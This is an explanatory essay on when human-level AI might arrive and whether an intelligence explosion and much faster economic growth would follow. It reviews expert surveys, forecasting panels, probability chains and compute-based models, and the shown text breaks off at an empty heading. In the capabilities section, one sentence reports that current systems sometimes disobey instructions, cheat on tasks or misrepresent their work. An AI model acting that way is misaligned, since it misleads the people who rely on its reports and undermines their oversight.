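# Human-level AI before 2100 and the case for an intelligence explosion after it

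## The three claims and how they fit together

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Many AI researchers expect someone to build it before 2100, and some expect two further changes to follow. AI systems would take over the work of improving AI, each generation helping to build a better one, until machines far exceeded the best human experts. Economic output would then grow many times faster than it does today. A person can accept the claim about human-level AI and reject the other two, and each of the three rests on a different kind of evidence.

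The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea of self-improving machines its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading systems do run on artificial neural networks. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), but no one did.

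Good starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone, so he doesn't explain how such a machine would come about. He also assumes that a better designer will keep finding improvements at a good pace, even if each one is harder to find than the last. Philosophers have since rebuilt the argument with explicit premises, and economists have tried to measure how quickly improvements get harder to find.

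Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence explosion*, moved the starting point back to human-level AI and gave it a deadline. They reviewed the evidence for and against three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

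"Substantial" and "good" are not numbers, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against the claims that use them. The claim about the explosion is also conditional, so a reader who thinks human-level AI is unlikely this century can still accept it. Muehlhauser and Salamon's last claim concerns what humanity stands to gain or lose. The third step in the argument here is growth in economic output, a narrower consequence that is easier to measure and that economists have modeled.

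### Superintelligence and the two explosions

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field of intellectual work. A program that can only play Go does not qualify, even if it beats every human. Some definitions are much stricter. *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) describes systems that far surpass biological humanity as a whole. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a superintelligence that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. Forecasters should give AI a lower probability of meeting these stricter definitions than of outclassing every individual expert.

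An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that years of progress take months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, referring only to the speed of AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use it more broadly to mean a century of progress across all of technology in a few years. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), a critic of the idea, describes it as the claim that artificial agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators. If AI progress ran ten times faster for a year and then stalled, that would be an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, but Thorstad could still deny that AI had become orders of magnitude more intelligent than its creators.

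A software intelligence explosion runs on better algorithms, data and code alone, while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* singles out this version because factories do not limit it. New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a company can use an improved AI system for the next round of research almost immediately.

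A productivity explosion is economic growth about ten times faster than today's, often put at 30% a year or more. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 30%, it would double in a little over two and a half years.

### What "human-level" covers

Writers agree least about the starting point. Many use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, Ben Goertzel introduced the term around 2007 as a contrast to "narrow" AI, such as a chess program. That contrast is about breadth and doesn't specify a level of skill, so anyone making a forecast has to add one.

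Several groups have looked at when human-level AI might arrive. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) report surveys of AI researchers, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports another from 2019. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts. Genewein and colleagues looked at the question because they needed a baseline for their study of what comes after AGI.

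| Source and term | Work that counts | Human standard | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: high-level machine intelligence | Most professions | A typical human | None |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*: human-level machine intelligence | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid for the task in 2019 | None |
| Grace and colleagues: high-level machine intelligence | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
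| Grace and colleagues: full automation of labor | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 | At most five times the cost of human labor |
| Genewein and colleagues: AGI | Most cognitive tasks | The median human | None |

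The largest substantive difference is physical work. "Every task" includes surgery and wiring a house, which the Forecasting Research Institute's test leaves out. AI could pass that test while people still did all the building, nursing and farming. A productivity explosion would then be harder to reach, because the work machines could not do would hold back the rest.

A date for "human-level AI" means little without the question that produced it, because wording can move a forecast by decades even when the substance hardly changes. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have thought of manual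 labor only when asked about occupations, or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility. Considering particular jobs first, such as truck driver and surgeon, may also have made them more cautious.

The choice of human standard also matters. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal" AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full" AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies. He expects three to six years between them, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. AI systems are also uneven, so the date AGI arrives will depend on their weakest skills. Since current AI is already superhuman in many respects, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks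 when it arrives.

The narrowest threshold is full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do every task in that field without human researchers. Chan and colleagues think it may come before the automation of most other work, because AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have a strong commercial motive to automate it and unmatched data on how their own staff work. If Chan and colleagues are right, an intelligence explosion could begin before human-level AI exists and could produce it. A forecaster who dates human-level AI by extending today's pace of progress, and considers an explosion only after that point, would miss this route and set the date too late.

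### How to put a probability on the chain

Write H for human-level AI by 2100, E for an intelligence explosion and G for a productivity explosion. The probability that all three happen is

P(H and E and G) = P(H) × P(E given H) × P(G given H and E).

Each factor after P(H) is a conditional probability, which assumes that the earlier events have happened. The explosion also needs its own time limit, because an explosion within two years of human-level AI is a much stronger claim than one within thirty.

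In this example with invented numbers, the chance of human-level AI by 2100 is 0.8, the chance of an intelligence explosion given human-level AI is 0.5, and the chance of a productivity explosion given both is 0.5. Out of 100 imagined futures, 80 contain human-level AI, 40 also contain an intelligence explosion, and 20 contain all three. The probability of all three is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

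The last factor is below 1 because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, even generally superhuman AI systems may not speed up technology much. Experiments take time, specialized materials need supply chains, and new products have to comply with regulation.

The 0.2 figure is the probability of one route to a productivity explosion. Another route does not require an intelligence explosion. Human-level AI is software, so its owners can copy it. If copies became cheap enough, an enormous number of human-level workers might raise output very quickly without building anything much smarter than themselves.

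Genewein and colleagues describe a milder form of this, which they call "Cognitive Industrialization". Hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by about 3, so they cautiously estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This would require the trend to last, but AI would not have to become more capable than it is now. They add that tasks which still need people could become bottlenecks, and that the most useful systems may need far more computing power than today's. Their estimate makes cheap machine labor plausible, but falling prices alone do not establish growth of 30% a year.

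Suppose, then, that this route has a 0.2 chance of success when no intelligence explosion occurs. Of the 80 futures with human-level AI, 40 have no intelligence explosion, and 8 of those 40 reach a productivity explosion anyway. Together with the 20 from the original route that makes 28, or

0.8 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.28.

This still assumes that no productivity explosion happens without human-level AI, and that AI affects the economy but the economy doesn't affect AI. In the growth model from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), higher output funds more research, so economic growth can help start an explosion.

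People who reason with chains like this make two common errors, and both usually make the answer too low. One is to treat dependent steps as if they were independent. In the example, the overall probability of an intelligence explosion is 0.4 and that of a productivity explosion is 0.28. A forecaster who multiplies these overall figures gets 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.28, or about 0.09, which is less than half the correct 0.2, because this counts the doubt about human-level AI three times. The steps may also share causes. If human-level AI turns out to need little computing power, it will probably arrive sooner, and its developers will be able to run more copies of it as researchers, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely too.

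The other error is to split a claim into so many steps that the product of their probabilities has to be small. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against a software intelligence explosion: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as long training runs. A sceptic could give AI developers a 0.7 chance of getting past each friction and multiply to get a 0.24 chance of getting past all four. Splitting each friction in two and using 0.7 again would lower the answer to 0.06 without any new evidence. The frictions also overlap. A more efficient training method, for example, saves compute and shortens the training run, so developers who get past one friction are more likely to get past another. Long lists of obstacles also tend to omit the ways around them. The remedy is to estimate the probability of each step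 assuming every earlier one has succeeded, and then to add the probability of reaching the same result by other routes.

### What AI can do in late 2026

Current forecasts start from AI systems that already do a good deal of expert work. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that in May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with 80% success. Genewein and colleagues list feats that are still expensive: AI systems have proved a result about the equations of fluid flow, produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating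 system. The systems are also unreliable. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's internal research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. AI research is not yet fully automated, but leading figures at several laboratories have signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic's Jack Clark, that the top companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". These leaders have a commercial interest in that belief, but they also see unreleased systems that outsiders do not.

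## What surveys and forecasting panels say

The most recent forecast to address 2100 directly comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys them every month, alongside members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and their median year was 2047.

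For these figures, panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, not when someone would build it. The system also has to be commercially available, so one that its developer kept for internal use would not count. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who had a clear view on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep them to themselves, the panel's date may fall some time after human-level AI first exists.

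A footnote in the Institute's write-up also describes AGI as AI that outperforms the top human at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a harder standard than the 90th-percentile professional in the question, so a panelist who had the footnote's standard in mind would have given a later date.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which the median expert gives AGI an even chance. The 2050 answer sets aside the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century at all. Multiplying each conditional chance by 0.8 puts that possibility back in:

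| By | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, so straight-line interpolation gives a date of about 2057.

Even that is rough, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. For example, three experts might give AGI a 90%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, an 80%, 30% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives overall chances for 2050 of 72%, 24% and 15%, with a median of 24%. An exact figure for LEAP would require each panelist's pair of answers.

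### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

Before LEAP, the best-known figures came from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in 2025. The answers are three years old and are now best read as history. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, but reached 50% for every occupation only by 2116. Human-level AI before 2100 therefore looks likely or unlikely depending on which question is used.

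The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations exceeded sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Part of it may come from the questionnaire. Grace and colleagues told only the people answering about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people answering about occupations first had to think of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that would happen, before giving a date for all jobs.

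The combined forecast also depends on how it was calculated. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Someone who gives a milestone a 10% chance within 50 years has not said when the chance will reach 50%, so the estimate of that date depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A date 93 years after the survey relies heavily on this kind of extrapolation.

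Averaging also gives doubters a strong influence on the combined forecast for late dates. If two in five respondents see almost no chance of human-level AI this century, the other three would have to average about 83% for the combined curve to reach 50% by 2100. A median of the respondents' own dates would fall this century as long as a majority gave dates this century.

The same survey contains a sharper contradiction about AI research, the job that matters most for an intelligence explosion. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that respondents on average gave about a 25% chance that AI could do every task by the early 2030s. Yet the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. AI that outdoes people at every task can do an AI researcher's job, so the chance of AI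 doing that job should be at least as high as the chance of it doing every task. Different people answered the two questions, and one figure is from an average curve while the other is a median, but these differences don't come close to explaining a fivefold gap. Most respondents probably had no worked-out view of how soon AI could do their jobs.

Both questions include physical work, which human-level AI does not require, so on that count both dates are too late. The task question is the better guide because it does not lead people to think of the hardest job. I would not treat 2047 as a firm belief of the field, though.

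Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

### How the dates have moved

Müller and Bostrom ran the oldest of these surveys in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent, out of 170, gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most professions as well as a typical person by 2040. AI Impacts used a harder standard, "every task", so its later dates do not by themselves mean that researchers had lost confidence.

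| Date of answers | Respondents | Event | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's experts | Most professions | 2040 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts' researchers | Every task / every occupation | 2061 / 2136 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts' researchers | Every task / every occupation | 2060 / 2164 |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts' researchers | Every task / every occupation | 2047 / 2116 |
| February 2026 | Metaculus users | AGI, including robotics | 2033 |
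| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most panelists agree AGI exists | About 2057 |

The task date barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, the one in which ChatGPT appeared. The occupation date moved 28 years later over the first period and 48 years earlier over the second. Few discoveries about AI could justify such large swings, which suggests that the occupation answers contain a lot of noise.

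In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, put AGI 50 years away. By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the median date was 2033, although it had moved two years later over the previous twelve months. Metaculus's definition is too strict in requiring general robotic skills, and too loose in not requiring the ability to carry out long projects or reach new scientific insights. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of people who work on national security, found a similar median best guess of 2032. LEAP's experts are more cautious than either group, and their question also requires agreement among panelists.

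AI Impacts has also released a fourth wave of its survey, run in December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". The answers are nearly two years old, and one already seems out of date. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

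### What respondents expect after human-level AI

Surveys offer much less evidence on the second claim, that superintelligence would follow. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions once human-level machines existed. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Among respondents from the hundred most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%.

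Each participant in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received one of three related questions, so only about 300 people answered each. The question closest to a definition of superintelligence covered machines vastly more capable than people "or vastly cheaper". The median respondent gave a 10% chance of such machines within two years of human-level AI and 60% within thirty. The 60% figure overstates belief in superintelligence by an unknown amount, because someone who expected only cheap copies of human-level workers could also have answered 60% or higher.

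Another group estimated the chance that machine intelligence would make technology improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. The medians were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. A third group judged an argument: if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. Their answers were spread out:

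| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The median answer falls in the middle row. 80,000 Hours reads it as about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, which is generous, because 47% of respondents thought the argument unlikely and 29% thought it likely. If another 4% had answered one row down, the median would have been "unlikely". Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

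The combined probability depends heavily on the time limit. Multiplying LEAP's 80% by the 60% for vastly better or cheaper machines within thirty years gives 48%, while using the two-year figure of 10% gives 8%. Neither product is very reliable, because the calculation mixes different people, years and definitions. But most researchers who answered evidently expected the step beyond human level to take more than two years, and many of them still expected it within a working lifetime.

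In LEAP's early waves, panelists compared scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could compress years of research into days or weeks. The Institute initially presented the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that respondents had to pick one of the three scenarios, so those who expected even less progress than the slow one had no option that matched their view. A member of the Institute's team replied that people were choosing the best match, which also covers more extreme outcomes, but added that the question was not designed to measure extremes. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute then reworded the result as a forecast of opinion, in which the average expert expects 23% of panelists to pick the rapid scenario as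 the best description of 2030.

A small pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about acceleration more directly. It asked eight people experienced in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The study measured progress in "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using older methods. Doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency therefore counts as a fourfold advance. Progress would count as having tripled in speed if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

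The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters rose to 18%, while the experts barely moved, to 20.5%. This supposition seems to have settled most of the disagreement between the groups without persuading either that acceleration was likely. The experts went above 50% when they supposed that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained doubtful.

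The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the world outside AI. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy consumption doubling within a year, as a proxy for economic upheaval. The median expert gave each event a chance above 18%, and the median superforecaster a chance below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, because superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. The exact medians are unreliable because there were only eighteen participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, the results show that people who agree about faster AI research can disagree almost completely about what it would do to the economy.

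### The reasons researchers give

In 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers explained their reasoning, which survey percentages don't show. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI systems would become better at coding, then take over parts of research, and eventually run whole research cycles by themselves. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. The researchers disagreed about what would happen along the path and how fast.

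Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly thought that incremental improvement would be enough. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough. Fifteen participants, on both sides of the argument, distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and they tended to think that coming up with ideas would be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that no one can reliably tell in advance which idea will change a field, so there is little to train a model on. Most ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. A professor disagreed and described AI research as a huge search through design choices, in which a system could keep testing and improving its own performance. On this view, enough computing power can substitute for a good deal of insight.

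The most common worry was computing power, raised in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as a physical limit on explosive growth, while others saw it as an engineering problem. Sixteen transcripts contain some technical doubt about an intelligence explosion. Participants broadly agreed that AI could automate AI research, but many doubted that the result would be explosive.

The split between companies and universities has several possible causes. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had seen progress overturn one objection after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Sceptics pointed out that companies need to impress investors, and company staff acknowledged that believers tend to leave universities for companies. First-hand knowledge and self-selection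 would both produce this split, and interviews cannot separate their effects.

In all three AI Impacts surveys up to 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI sooner than those with degrees from North America. But participants who knew the Chinese research community told Field and colleagues that it was widely sceptical of an intelligence explosion. This is hearsay from a few people, and Asia is much larger than China, but researchers can be confident about human-level AI and still doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow.

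### Forecasts by named people

The heads of the leading laboratories give some of the earliest dates. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal" AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. He expects "full" AGI, a system that could do original science, three to six years after minimal AGI, which implies a date in the early 2030s.

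Many of their peers also expect that AI research is close to being automated. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), the statement that laboratory leaders signed, has 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies. It warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate rapidly, but gives no date or probability. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, went further, commenting that the laboratories are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

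Leading figures in AI have given dates for AGI that are more than a century apart. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford asked them for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of arriving. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, answered 2029, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, answered 2200. The average was 2099. These answers predate nearly all the systems that current forecasts are based on, so they are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. They are better evidence that prominent people in the field can disagree widely, since Kurzweil and Brooks had both followed AI for decades.

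### Who answers, and how the wording changes the result

Any summary of what experts believe depends on who counts as an expert. Staff at AI companies know about unreleased systems, but most joined because they thought the technology would matter. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI could do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Some of that difference must reflect the jobs themselves, since AI is unusually good at programming.

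Surveying all published AI researchers reduces this kind of selection but doesn't eliminate it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that the field may attract people who are optimistic about its potential. Non-response could also bias the results. In 2023, AI Impacts offered a $50 reward to researchers at 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% replied. Those with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Most groups responded at similar rates, though, and researchers from the four newly added venues held similar views to the rest. Seniority and specialty probably don't skew the sample badly, but these checks cannot show whether people with strong views about AI's future were more likely to reply.

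Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and ended up with 25 participants, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. They also recruited from workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and sought out people who disagreed. This is a sensible way to collect arguments but would be a poor way to estimate what share of the field holds each view, which they do not claim to have done.

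The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than the choice of respondents. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, cited in the critique of LEAP, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when answering as a percentage. When the format was "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Questions about AGI involve less extreme probabilities and have not produced so large a difference, but the seventy-year gap between tasks and occupations is the same kind of effect. People asked about unfamiliar events seem to build an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

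Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 51% of AI researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question set no date, so researchers who expect AGI in 2030 and researchers who expect it in 2300 could both have agreed.

### The record of past forecasts

No one has a track record of forecasting AGI, because by most definitions it hasn't happened yet. Forecasts of nearer milestones offer a partial test. In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Something company leaders promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

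Todd includes himself among the forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress. As a LEAP panelist in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He attributes part of the error to assuming that test scores rise linearly. Early on, steady progress tends to multiply a benchmark score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will soon predict scores that are much too low.

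LEAP's experts made similar mistakes in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks after the survey closed. The set contained only 15 problems, which makes the result weak evidence about the experts' judgment, but it would take a great deal of luck for a model to reach that score five years earlier than expected.

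By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public predictions about AI. Only one had come true, the forecast that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its list will collect bold claims that fail. Its results are compatible with Todd's because famous individuals tended to predict advances too early, while large panels predicted them too late.

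Researchers have not always erred in the same direction. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in both 2016 and later surveys, and by 2023 the forecast dates for 15 of them had moved later. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, including Todd, have been right. Panels have badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics and programming, but that error does not extend to economic effects, and it extends only partly to AGI, which also requires skills that those tests leave out.

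LEAP's recent errors are still large enough to affect how one reads its answers. At the start of wave 8, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a skilled person about 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured just over three hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). AI seems to have done so within about a year.

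Panelists revise their views slowly. Over nine months, experts who answered both times raised their rating of AI's expected impact by 2040 only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs 0.4. By May 2026 the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would rank with agriculture or the rise of humans, the two highest levels. LEAP's next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), dealt with risks, so the answers about 2100 predate the autumn's mathematical results. Those results are a reason to move the median year somewhat earlier than 2057. They are a weaker reason to raise the 80%, because much of the remaining doubt is about whether AI can match professionals in every non-physical occupation, and mathematics is only one.

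## Forecasts of the arrival date from trends and statistical models

A forecaster can also calculate a date from data, so readers can see and dispute the assumption that produces it. The earliest calculations used only the history of AI and of similar goals. Later ones estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, and most current forecasts extrapolate from measurements of what AI systems can already do.

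### Forecasts from history alone

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked how likely AGI should seem to someone who knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not succeeded. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method as a series of trials, any of which might produce AGI. The forecaster chooses a start date, decides what counts as a trial, and sets the chance that the first trial succeeds by looking at how other ambitious research goals have fared. Every failure then lowers the chance for the next trial a little. If the first trial has a 1 in k chance, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials, after n failures, is

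m ÷ (k + n + m − 1).

Davidson's central estimate started from about a 1 in 300 chance of AGI per year. If each year counts as one trial, there were 65 failures by the end of 2020, and the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2100 was 80 ÷ 444, or 18%. Counting trials by researchers' labor or computing power gives more trials per year, because both have grown quickly. Davidson weighed these versions and settled on 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* summarizes. Davidson's range for 2100 was 5% to 35% (*Report on semi-informative priors*, 2021).

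Rerunning the yearly version at the end of 2026 gives 74 ÷ 444, or 17%. The estimate has fallen slightly over the six years when AI improved most, because the only evidence the formula uses is that AGI has not arrived. It is therefore a reasonable starting point but a poor forecast. Davidson later built a model that uses evidence about computing power and algorithms. With his own parameter values, its Monte Carlo analysis gives an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100.

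### Forecasts from the computing power of the brain

Ajeya Cotra's draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), was the most influential forecast of its time. It estimated when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. A person reaches their early thirties after about 10^9 seconds, so one guess was that training might require about 10^24 operations, as many as a brain performs while growing up. At the other extreme, Cotra used the computation in the evolution of animal brains, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave most weight to figures in between, which estimated the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain using methods like those of 2020.

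Cotra then projected hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and AI developers' budgets to estimate the year someone could afford each amount of computation. The combined results gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050 and 78% by 2100.

The lowest of these guesses has since proved too low. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the human-lifetime figure, and it did not transform the world. Other assumptions made the forecast too late. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computing power needed every two to three years, but Genewein and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which halves it in under eight months. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

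The method's main weakness, which faster inputs can't fix, is that it estimates when a training run of a certain size will become affordable but can't check progress against the skills of existing systems. Cotra now works at METR, which measures those skills directly. In early 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* described software forecasts Cotra had made the month before as "much too conservative".

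### How METR measures a time horizon

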